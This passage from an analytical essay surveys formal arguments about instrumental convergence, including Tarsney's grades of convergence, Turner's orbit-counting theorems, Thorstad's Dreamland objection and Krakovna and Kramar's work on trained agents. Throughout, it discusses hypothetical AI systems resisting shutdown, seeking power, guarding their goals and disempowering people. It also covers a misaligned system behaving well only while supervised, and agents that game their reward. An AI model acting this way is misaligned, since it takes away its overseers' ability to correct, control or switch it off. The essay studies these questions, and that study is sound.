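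A preference for more later choices also doesn't necessarily make people a target. People might threaten the agent's existence, and so its later choices. But Gallow points out that other agents also tend to force choices on it, so it might face fewer choices in a future without people. He thinks the biases towards less chance, unchanged goals and more later choices may give us reason to worry, but don't by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome.

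### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

Tarsney assumes less about goals. He requires only that a goal remain equally likely if we swap its utilities between outcomes, and, as described earlier, that no region of goal space be ruled out and that complete indifference have a probability of zero. His results have to hold for every distribution that satisfies these three conditions, including those where the utilities of different outcomes aren't independent, or where high utilities are more or less common than low ones.

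Tarsney considers an agent that must choose between two situations, each of which will let it choose from a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that situation with probability 1. Tarsney then defines power in four ways and proves how strongly each is convergent.

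| One situation gives more power than another if its lotteries | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | Strict |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| include all of the other's, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one 80%, leaving 10% for each. The strong position extends the agent's choices in every direction. The pi machine, whose utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.4 and 0, can get an expected utility of 0.84 in the strong position and 0.68 in the weak one. For any goal, the strong position is better by 0.3 times the highest utility minus 0.1 times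 the sum of all three. This difference is positive unless the three utilities are equal.

Tarsney adds that an agent will take some risk to gain this kind of power. The pi machine would accept up to a 19% chance of shutdown, its worst outcome, to try to move from the weak position to the strong one.

Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates the familiar list of convergent aims. An agent that survives can usually choose not to act, so we might suppose that it can still bring about whatever would have happened if it had died. An agent that receives free information can ignore it. More money or energy may help an agent whatever its goals, although he considers this connection more tenuous because it requires considerable idealisation.

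Absolute convergence also requires that agents don't care how they reach an outcome. Tarsney accepts that it would fail if agents could have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular acts. To estimate the effect, we can treat each outcome reached from the strong position as different from the same outcome reached from the weak one, as in Gallow's grand world decisions. If all six utilities are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the agent has about a 61% chance of choosing the strong position. Tarsney suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it.

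### When power doesn't predict a choice

Real options are rarely so easy to rank, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations can be even weakly convergent. His proof compares two kinds of power. In one situation with four possible outcomes, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another with the same outcomes, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

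Suppose an agent is easy to please, so that one outcome is worth 0 to it and the other three are worth 1. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives it only 5/6. Now suppose the agent is hard to please, so that one outcome is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0. Ruling out an outcome gives it at most 1/3, while raising the probability of the good one gives it 1/2. An ignorance distribution can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions and still put nearly all its probability on either kind of agent. So whichever situation we rank higher, some permissible distribution makes a random agent almost certain to choose the other.

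The same problem affects the shutdown example, in which resisting can lead to any of the three outcomes and complying always leads to shutdown. Suppose exactly one outcome is worth 1 to the machine and the others 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the valuable one. The machine resists unless the valuable outcome is shutdown, so the probability of resisting is 2/3. If instead exactly one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1, with each equally likely to be the bad one, the machine resists only if shutdown is the bad one, so the probability is 1/3. Distributions that satisfy Tarsney's conditions can give probabilities arbitrarily close to either figure, while the uniform distribution over the cube gives 1/2.

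None of these distributions favours one outcome over another. They differ in whether an unknown agent will find most outcomes good or most of them bad, and it isn't clear what we should expect when we know nothing about its goals. Gallow makes high and low utilities equally likely, which is a natural choice but a substantive one. A machine that wants only to prove a particular theorem, for example, finds every outcome without a proof worthless.

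### Near-absolute power

Prediction becomes easier if the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because it can choose its favourite outcome. No agent is likely to have such power, but small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes to their expected utility. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is therefore almost as well off.

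How much an agent will risk for this power depends on how it values its present prospects. Suppose it values success at almost 1 and failure at 0. If it values its present prospects at 0.2, it will make the attempt whenever its chance of success is above about 20%. If it values them at 0.9, the chance has to be above about 90%. An agent that is easily satisfied therefore needs a better chance of success before it will make the attempt.

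Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about superhuman agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours. Today even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to such power, and seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. Calculating how likely such agents are to seek power would require a well-motivated distribution over their goals, which he leaves to later research.

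He also doesn't settle when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another can't all have such power, so for them, seeking power involves disempowering others to some extent.

### Similar outcomes and similar utilities

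Gallow's independence condition is hard to accept as a description of real goals. An agent delighted with a world that contains a million paperclips will presumably be pleased with one that contains a million and one. Commenters on Gallow's draft raise this objection, and one proposes using a Gaussian process instead, a distribution that can give similar worlds similar utilities.

Proposition 3 still holds after this change. The pairing argument requires only that each goal be as likely as its mirror image, which is true under a Gaussian process with the same average utility for every world. The probability of resisting shutdown therefore remains one half.

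The figures for sequences of choices do change. In the example about keeping goals, suppose the agent cares almost entirely about the prize, so that getting *a* is worth nearly the same whether or not its goals change. Half of such agents prefer *b*, so they keep their goals. The others prefer *a* and barely care whether their goals change, so about half of them keep their goals too. The probability of keeping goals rises from 2/3 to about 3/4. But if the agent cares almost entirely about whether its goals change, it has in effect only two outcomes to compare, and the probability falls to about 1/2.

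The commenter who objects to Proposition 3 describes a larger example: an agent can edit a list of 1,000 numbers over a million steps. The agent can make small edits from the start, or first improve its technology so that later edits have a greater effect. The commenter expects the vast majority of random utility functions to favour improving the technology first. Gallow replies that he isn't confident either way, because more plans may begin with improving the technology, but their results may also be less predictable. The commenter answers that making the environment fully predictable and keeping the number of available acts the same would remove both effects.

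A smaller version shows how much depends on similarity. Suppose an agent can change a number from 0 to either −1 or 1, but better technology would let it choose between −10 and 10 instead. If the four results have independent utilities with the same distribution, the best one is equally likely to be in either pair, so the agent wants the technology with probability 1/2. If its utility always rises or always falls as the number increases, the best result is always −10 or 10, so every such agent wants the technology. If it wants the number to stay as close to 0 as possible, it has no use for the technology.

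Gallow chose the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the convergence thesis, and he asks a critic who thinks it is wrong to say which one is right. The critics are right that independence is unrealistic, but replacing it requires saying which worlds an agent will regard as similar, and that is already information about its goals. Thorstad likewise reads Gallow as showing that arguments from power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what motivates them.

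### An argument without a distribution

We could try to avoid this problem by deriving an incentive that every goal of a certain kind creates. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026) takes this approach to people's power to override a machine. It considers goals that take time to achieve and that the machine can achieve only if it keeps running with its goal unchanged. If people might intervene, the machine can expect to achieve less than it otherwise could.

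For example, suppose a machine could expect to achieve 1 unit of its goal if nobody interfered, but there is a 2% chance that its operators will intervene and halve what it achieves. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 units. A lower chance of intervention would reduce this loss, whether the machine's goal was to make paperclips or compute digits of pi. Clark argues that Gallow's doubts about how to choose a distribution don't affect this conclusion, because the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on which distribution is chosen.

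However, the argument holds only if people's existence and welfare are not part of achieving the goal, and if the machine treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. A machine that thinks its operators might catch its mistakes might want them to keep their power to intervene. Clark acknowledges that his claim is almost true by definition once these conditions are met. To turn it into a probability, we would still need to know how likely a machine is to have such a goal and to regard it as settled.

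We would also need to know how strong the incentive is. Clark concedes to Gallow that direction without magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction", and notes that hardware failures and rival agents create the same kind of expected loss. In the example, eliminating the chance of intervention would gain the machine only 0.01, so if it had to give up 0.03 to do so, it would do better to leave its operators alone. Clark accepts that for a well-behaved machine, which people have little reason to stop, the expected loss is already close to zero, and it would not be worth giving up much to reduce it.

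## Counting by permuting rewards, and how the description changes the count

Turner and colleagues also try to avoid choosing a distribution, but they still count goals. They take any goal, list all the goals that assign the same numbers to states of the world in a different arrangement, along with the original, and count how many on the list favour each act. They prove that in many environments, including many where an agent can be switched off, at least as many goals on every list favour keeping options open as favour closing them off.

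### States, rewards and power

Their model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an act, and the state and act together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which represents the final goal, gives every state a number that the agent collects at each step it spends there.

Later rewards may count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An agent with a rate close to 0 cares about little beyond the next state, while one with a rate close to 1 cares mostly about where it ends up, because it will spend almost all its time there. The main result about shutdown applies to the limiting case, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future.

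Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an agent can achieve from it. They take a probability distribution over reward functions, find the most reward per step the agent could collect under each one, and average the results. They leave out the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A machine that is permanently off stays in one state, whose reward is 1/2 on average. A machine that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers gets the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

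Power in this sense is not power over people. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to save the whales, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek it tend to disempower others. Seeking power also isn't always best. In one of their examples, one path gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is a detour two thirds of the time.

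Power also depends on the distribution. If we are certain that the reward is 1 in the off state and 0 everywhere else, the off state has the most power.

### What "most" means

To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues permute the rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make by reassigning its rewards among the states.

Suppose a machine will end up in one of four final states. If it complies with its operators, it is switched off. If it resists, it stays on and can choose to prove theorems, make paperclips or write poems forever. The four states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, and nothing else is rewarded. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states, and together they make up the orbit. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, so complying is best in a quarter of the orbit and resisting is best in the other 18 cases.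 Any other four distinct rewards give the same count.

In their terms, most reward functions favour one act over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first act as favour the second. This is a weak sense of "most", because an orbit split twelve against twelve satisfies it. So does an orbit in which no member has a preference, such as that of a reward function that gives all four states a 5. A second result shows that if the first act offers something extra that is best under some reward function, then in at least one orbit more members favour the first act than the second.

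The proof is that any reward function that makes off the best state can be turned into one that favours resisting by swapping the rewards for off and for proving theorems. Different reward functions remain different after this swap, so at least as many members of the orbit favour resisting as favour complying.

The general theorem requires a symmetry. After some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do by choosing one act must be among the things it could do by choosing the other. A related result covers agents that maximise average reward. If such an agent could stay for ever in any of two or more states, then for each of those states, most reward functions lead the agent to end up somewhere else. This applies to the off state, but also to standing still in the exact centre of a room, and Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a robot that could idle there. The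 robot can pass through the centre on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave the off state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid being off altogether.

The earlier shutdown example lacks this symmetry because a machine that resists can't choose its outcome. Two of the three permutations of (1, 0, 0) favour resisting, but only one of the three permutations of (1, 1, 0) does. So neither act is favoured by most goals in this sense of "most".

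### Why the count looks free of a prior

The orbit count doesn't require us to decide how common it is for an agent to like nearly everything, which Tarsney's conditions left open. In the four-state example, an agent that is easy to please might have the rewards (1, 1, 1, 0), and one that is hard to please might have (1, 0, 0, 0), which belongs to a different orbit. In the first orbit, resisting is better under one member, complying is better under none, and the two are equally good under three. In the second, resisting is better under three and complying under one. Resisting is better more often than complying in both orbits, so it doesn't matter how we weight one orbit against the other.

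The theorems also apply to someone who already has opinions about the agent's goal, because we can permute a probability distribution over reward functions just as we permute a single reward function. But they don't give that person a reason to change their mind. Someone who is certain that off has the reward of 10 should still predict that the machine will comply, even though 18 of the 24 permutations favour resisting.

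To turn the count into a probability, we have to treat the members of each orbit as equally likely, though we need no prior for comparing orbits. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" weights members equally, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Equal weighting amounts to Tarsney's condition that a goal remain equally likely if we swap its utilities between outcomes. Under that condition, the probability of resisting in the four-state example is 3/4, as long as no two rewards are equal. If developers usually give the off state the highest reward, complying is more likely, even though the count still favors resisting 18 to 6.

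### Dividing the off state

Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the machine has a standby light and can choose which of six colours it will show after shutdown. If each colour counts as a separate state, there are six ways to be off and three ways to be on. With nine distinct rewards, the highest falls on an off state in two thirds of the orbit, so complying is now best in that share of cases. The machine hasn't changed, and we have only started to distinguish colours. Gallow's lower bound fell for a similar reason when we split "carry on" into two acts.

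Thorstad turns this into an objection with what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave. Inside Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying out. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions then favour going in.

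Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can easily remove the danger by teaching their machines about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but defenders who give it must give up the method of counting. If an agent would treat a thousand sheep-counting states much as it treats one off state, the fact that there is only one off state is little evidence that the agent will avoid it.

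Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorems, had already answered an objection of this kind. In *MDPs are not subjective*, a post on his website, he argues that we can't choose how to divide a situation into states, because the states are fixed by how the environment works and by developers' decisions about what information an agent receives and which acts it can take. An agent that plays Pac-Man, for instance, might receive the picture on the screen. Someone who claimed that death by the red ghost is "5 googolplex" different states would be wrong about how the developers encoded the game. Turner adds that if the claim were true, optimal agents really would tend to die immediately, because they would have so many choices. He therefore seems committed to Thorstad's first answer for any agent that can tell the states of Dreamland apart.

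In the comments on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one reader objects that the argument only moves the choice to the developers, who could have encoded the game differently. Pac-Man might have just three states: the start, death and living happily ever after. Survival and death would then have one final state each, and the count would be even. Turner replies that he isn't claiming there is one correct encoding. To predict what AI systems will do, he would consider the encodings developers might use, decide for each one which reward functions they are likely to assign, and then apply the theorems. This procedure is sensible, but deciding which reward functions are likely requires a probability distribution over goals, which the count had seemed to make unnecessary.

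Including a record of the past in the state can also remove the majority. A commenter called ofer imagines a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, no two courses of action lead to the same state, and every act leaves equally many futures open. The same is true of a chatbot whose state is the conversation so far. If it chooses between two messages in each of ten rounds, 512 of the 1,024 possible sequences begin with each message. Turner agrees that no aim is convergent in such an environment. The commenter objects that a chatbot rewarded for what its customer pays might still do best by manipulating the customer and seizing resources. Turner answers that this claim concerns one reward function, not most. They can both be right, so an even count is no evidence that a particular chatbot is safe.

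### Better and worse descriptions

The best reply to Dreamland is that some descriptions are better motivated than others. If a machine can choose the colour of its light before it shuts down, it can presumably also choose it while it stays on. There are then 18 ways to be on and 6 ways to be off, so an off state is best in 6 cases out of 24, again a quarter. Distinguishing colours changed the result only because we did it only for the off states. More generally, goals can depend on real differences between outcomes, such as whether a bridge stands or whether anyone has proved a theorem, and a machine that is off can bring about fewer of these differences than one that is on. Dreamland reverses the count only because Thorstad gives the machine an enormous choice of things to do there.

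This is a good reason to think the count leans towards staying on, but it doesn't settle by how much. If we distinguish only on from off, each is best in half of cases. With three ways to be on and one way to be off, staying on is best in 75% of cases, and with 999 ways to be on it is best in 99.9%. We could apply any of these descriptions evenly to both sides, yet the share of goals that favour staying on ranges from half to nearly all.

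Most ways of being on may also be harmless. Suppose 990 of the 999 leave people in control and only nine require the machine to disempower them. Staying on is then best in 999 cases out of 1,000, but a harmful state is best in only nine. A machine that controlled the planet might be able to bring about far more than nine distinct outcomes. Harmful states could then be in the majority, but this again depends on which differences we count. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they don't prove it.

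The reply also makes the count depend on which differences the agent cares about. An agent indifferent to colours has in effect one off state, and an agent that cares about them slightly has somewhere between one and six. Critics raised the same question of similarity about Gallow's independent utilities, and we can't answer it without knowing something about the agent's goals.

### Agents that can be steered

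Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to systems that don't. It covers any decision-making procedure with settings, such as a utility function or the rewards that developers use in training. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of its settings turns every case in which it favours the first set into a case in which it favours the second.

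In Turner and Tadepalli's introductory example, Pac-Man can die or can escape the ghost and eat either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and death has the highest utility in two of them. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns these two assignments into four different ones, and Pac-Man escapes in all four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if *n* permutations each turn the settings that favour one set of outcomes into settings that favour a second set, and no two permutations produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour the second set as settings that favour the first. Here *n* is 2, so at least twice as many settings favour escape as favour death, which is more informative than "at least as many".

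The agent doesn't have to be good at getting what it wants for the argument to hold. An agent that always brought about its least valued outcome would also escape death under four of the six settings, and an agent that picked an outcome at random would have a two-thirds chance of escaping under any setting. The argument fails for a procedure that chooses death under every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. Their central theorem also doesn't require a finite environment, though they don't yet see how to apply it to some infinite ones. But they still count every member of an orbit equally, and the result still depends on what we permute.

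Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theory with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring rooms full of traps. The player starts with five possible moves, including climbing down a ladder. If we permute the rewards for the moves, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour the ladder. Now suppose every move except the ladder is fatal. Most of the reward functions we get by permuting the rewards for moves then favour dying. If we instead permute the rewards for what happens later, most favour climbing down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second kind of retargetability more worrying and more useful in practice.

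The strength of the tendency also depends on what the reward is based on. If it can depend on everything the agent sees after 1,000 steps, the settings that lead the agent out of the first room outnumber those that keep it in by a very large factor, because far more screens are possible outside the room. If the reward depends only on which items the agent has collected, and the agent can explore just three more rooms, Turner and Tadepalli's argument guarantees only that at least as many settings lead the agent out as keep it in.

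The permuted settings must also be among those we are willing to consider, and Thorstad's second answer conflicts with this condition. Suppose we consider only reward functions that treat the six colours of the standby light alike. Start with a reward of 10 for each of the six off states, and 6, 3 and 1 for the three on states. We can't move a 10 to an on state without giving the off states unequal rewards, so no allowed permutation favours resisting. To recover the majority of three to one, we would have to merge the six off states into one before counting.

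An agent must also be capable enough for a change of reward to redirect it. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for items could get it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. This assumes that training agents on different rewards would give them different internal goals.

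### What Turner has said since

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) drew strong conclusions from these results. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also wrote that, since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Here he inferred a probability about an agent directly from a share of goals.

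Turner has since become much more critical of this work. The theorems in the first paper describe the policies that would earn the most reward, and he now thinks it was a mistake to assume that trained agents aim at reward. As a footnote in the paper with Tadepalli explains, rewards change a network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner has said that the first paper makes this mistake very strongly and the second less so, and that it led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving such theorems. He now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, but he still thinks the second paper might apply to realistic agents. He thinks it is informative about the default incentives of agents that choose according to outcomes they care about, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

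Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, goes further and argues that there is insufficient evidence that future large language models will pose an existential risk ("x-risk") on their own, unless someone prompts them to take on large-scale tasks. He is still concerned about agents that people build deliberately, about misuse by states and about the centralisation of power.

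## From the share of possible goals to the probability for a trained system

In his dissertation, Turner inferred how an agent would probably behave from the share of goals that conflict with ours. That inference works only if people's ways of building AI systems produce goals in roughly the same proportions. The distribution of produced goals gives the probability that a system ends up with each goal, given how developers design and train such systems. Step 3 of the argument for danger is about the AI that people build, so it needs a probability under this distribution. A share under an ignorance distribution can replace that probability only if the favouring goals are roughly as common under both distributions.

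Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues that any claim of instrumental convergence depends on assumptions about which goals AI systems have and how they turn goals into plans. He is responding to the view that the danger comes from the task itself, because most plans for achieving something very hard would harm people, whatever system carried them out. Suppose a dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance. That 20-point difference is a fact about the world, but whether a system picks the safe plan despite its lower chance of success depends on the system's goals and how it chooses between plans.

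### How far training can tilt the odds

Suppose training makes no region of goal space more than *K* times as likely as the ignorance distribution does. Let *d* be the share of goals, under the ignorance distribution, that don't favour the aim. These goals form a region, so a trained system has one of them with probability at most *K* × *d*, and has a goal that favours the aim with probability at least 1 − *K* × *d*.

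If exceptions make up 1% of goals and *K* is 10, the probability of an exception is at most 10%. If *K* is 100, the limit is 100%, so training could make every exception 100 times as likely as before and every other goal impossible.

We can also measure selection in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. Seven bits leave 1/128 of them, or less than 1%. So about seven yes-or-no facts about a goal could be enough to confine it to the exceptions.

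| Share of goals that are exceptions | A favouring goal is certain to be more likely than not if *K* is below | Selection that could leave only exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 2 bits |
| 10% | 5 | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 50 | 6.6 bits |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 20 bits |

The first row matches the earlier machine with four final states, for which being off is best under a quarter of the reward functions. If training doubles the weight of those functions, the machine is as likely to accept shutdown as to resist it.

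Selection could have this effect, but it doesn't have to. Suppose there are 1,000 goals, 10 of which are exceptions, and developers halve the set seven times, leaving about eight goals. All eight might be exceptions if the developers select for accepting shutdown, but if they select for something unrelated, such as an interest in chess, we should expect exceptions to still make up about 1% of the set.

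There may also be no finite *K*. For example, developers might build only machines that are indifferent to the colour of the laboratory walls, and the goals of such machines have zero volume in the space of possible goals. We would have to merge outcomes that differ only in wall colour before the bound could apply, and choosing which outcomes to merge is the difficulty that Dreamland raised.

A commenter on Turner's post defends counting with an example from physics. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you won't trap nearly all the gas on one side, and a good rough explanation is that very few arrangements of the molecules look like that. The explanation holds even though a device that tracked the molecules and moved the door very quickly could trap the gas. The commenter thinks "most programs that achieve this would kill people" might be a similarly good rough explanation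 of danger from AI, but isn't sure that it is. The weakest part of the comparison seems to be that someone who closes an ordinary door doesn't select molecules, whereas developers repeatedly test what a system does and adjust it. If the exceptions had a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰, as in the physics discussed earlier, it would take more than 660 bits of selection to leave only exceptions, but none of the results about goals gives a share nearly that small.

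Training supplies more than seven bits of selection on behaviour. A machine that chose at random between a helpful and an unhelpful reply would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the helpful one ten times in a row, which corresponds to ten bits of selection, and chatbots routinely give ten helpful replies in a row. The bound is therefore of little use for real systems unless we know which goals this selection removes.

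### Why training might leave dangerous goals in place

Developers reward a system for something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The selection was strong but favoured the wrong behaviour, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Another agent in Thorstad's survey learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to seek the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

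More training of the same kind might not help. Ngo and colleagues argue that a system with a misaligned goal will behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high reward it earns then reinforces the misaligned goal. More generally, if two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, they earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't favour the safer one.

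Carlsmith's premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones is already a claim about what developers will produce, but how hard a system is to build doesn't determine how often developers will build it. Safe aircraft are much harder to build than unsafe ones, yet nearly every airliner lands safely because manufacturers learn from crashes and regulators ground bad designs. To get a probability from Carlsmith's premise, we would need to know how hard developers will try and whether they will notice when they fail. They might not notice, since advanced systems are hard to interpret.

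Thorstad accepts that some misspecification and misgeneralisation will escape detection. He denies that the known examples come close to the degree of misalignment that catastrophe would require, and notes that many of them involve very simple systems. In one, tomatoes suffer because an agent has a bucket on its head. Getting from that failure to a machine that would disempower humanity requires a further argument, and he thinks nobody has yet given a convincing one.

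### Weighting goals by simplicity

Bostrom remarks in his 2012 paper that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. This suggests that we could give simple goals more weight, using a distribution that neither treats all goals equally nor depends on a particular training method. One way is to write every goal in a fixed language of 0s and 1s and halve its weight for each extra digit. A goal that takes 20 digits to write then has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30.

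If human values take a great many digits to describe, this weighting makes them very rare among goals. The implications for survival are less clear, because "let the operators switch you off" is about as short as "don't let the operators switch you off", so simplicity alone gives neither goal a large advantage. The better argument from simplicity is that a short goal has little room for clauses that protect people, so a machine whose goal is to count sand might have no reason to limit the damage it does.

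The weights also depend on the language used to describe goals. In a language that has one short word for "what the operators would want", wanting that is a simple goal. Translating from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of binary digits, which mathematicians can often ignore when they compare very long descriptions. It matters here, because seven extra digits change a goal's weight by a factor of 128, enough to overturn a majority of 99%.

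Bostrom's remark applies to a programmer who has to write the goal by hand. A system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing represents a good deal of what people want, so specifying that as its goal may take few extra digits. Unfortunately, specifying the goal of getting a high rating from the operators may take just as few.

### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take up part of that task in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They ask how many of the goals consistent with an agent's training favour avoiding shutdown.

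"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward for each state. The learned reward may differ from the one developers used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the training states is the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

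Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in this set of compatible goals. They place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. If it shuts down, it collects the off state's reward once. If it stays on, it can reach various other states, none of which it visited in training. Some of these are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them and collecting their rewards.

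With a discount rate of 0.9, a recurrent state that the agent enters on the next step and never leaves is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times its reward. Suppose the off state has a reward of 10 and every such recurrent state has a reward of 0.5. Staying on is then worth at most 5 and shutting down is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards of the off state and one recurrent state, staying on is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0.5, so the agent stays on.

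The swapped goal still fits the training, because the agent visited neither state in training. If there are *n* suitable recurrent states, we can make *n* different swaps. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that at least *n* compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours it. The share that favours avoiding it is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% if *n* is 9.

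A recurrent state is suitable if the agent cares enough about the future for repeated visits to outweigh a single visit to the off state. With a discount rate of 0.5, a state that takes three steps to reach is worth only 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or half its reward, so swapping might not change the agent's choice. More states become suitable as the discount rate approaches 1.

The result also shows that a share can still hold after very strong selection. Suppose only one goal in a million fits the training. If we draw uniformly from those goals, each is a million times as likely as before, so the *K* × *d* bound guarantees nothing. But if there are nine suitable recurrent states, at most 10% of the goals that fit favour shutdown.

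The theorem is so strong because it assumes that training does not constrain the rewards of unvisited states. The figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) is the same however long the agent trained, and even if it accepted shutdown a million times in training, as long as the new states are different from the old ones. That assumption is hard to believe for a system that learns general features of its surroundings. Krakovna and Kramar start by describing goals in terms of features, and only then simplify them to a separate reward for each state. If an agent has learned to want its operators to get what they ask for, that feature is present in new states as well, so the swap may produce a goal that the agent would never have learned.

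In CoinRun, training determined what the agent did in the altered levels, even though it had taught the agent to value the wrong feature, which is a problem for developers. If the agent's rewards in those levels had been arbitrary, it would have had no particular reason to run to the end. It ran there because it had learned to value a feature that the old and new levels shared.

The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. Suppose that every state, including the off state, gives the agent a reward of -1. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on forever gives a total of -10 and shutting down gives -1, so the agent shuts down. Swapping rewards between states doesn't change this, because they are all the same. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their assumptions, along with the random choice of goal, and call for research into how likely the assumptions are to hold.

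### Whether the other goals could easily have arisen

Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent is likely to want from permutations of its goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values gives us someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing.

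Adding more crimes to Thorstad's options raises the share of permutations in which a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have been a criminal. Suppose he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. A crime then ranks highest in 18 of the 24 permutations, or three quarters, up from one half.

He argues that the same is true of a superintelligent system that would rather shut down than harm people. Its training data and capacity for moral learning could be far from perfect and still lead it to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The number of harmful goals it might have had instead does not affect how it came to have its goals.

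As evidence about real systems, Thorstad points out that language models show a good deal of moral understanding. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and asked whether it would give people tumours. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Tarsney similarly cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's argument that agents built on language models are easier to align reliably than agents built by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does.

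Thorstad is right that being able to write down a permuted goal is no evidence that it could easily have arisen. But his example persuades us partly because most of us have met many people who would help an old lady and few who would rob her. We have no comparable experience of superintelligent machines, and the two sides are arguing about whether training will do for them what biology and upbringing do for people.

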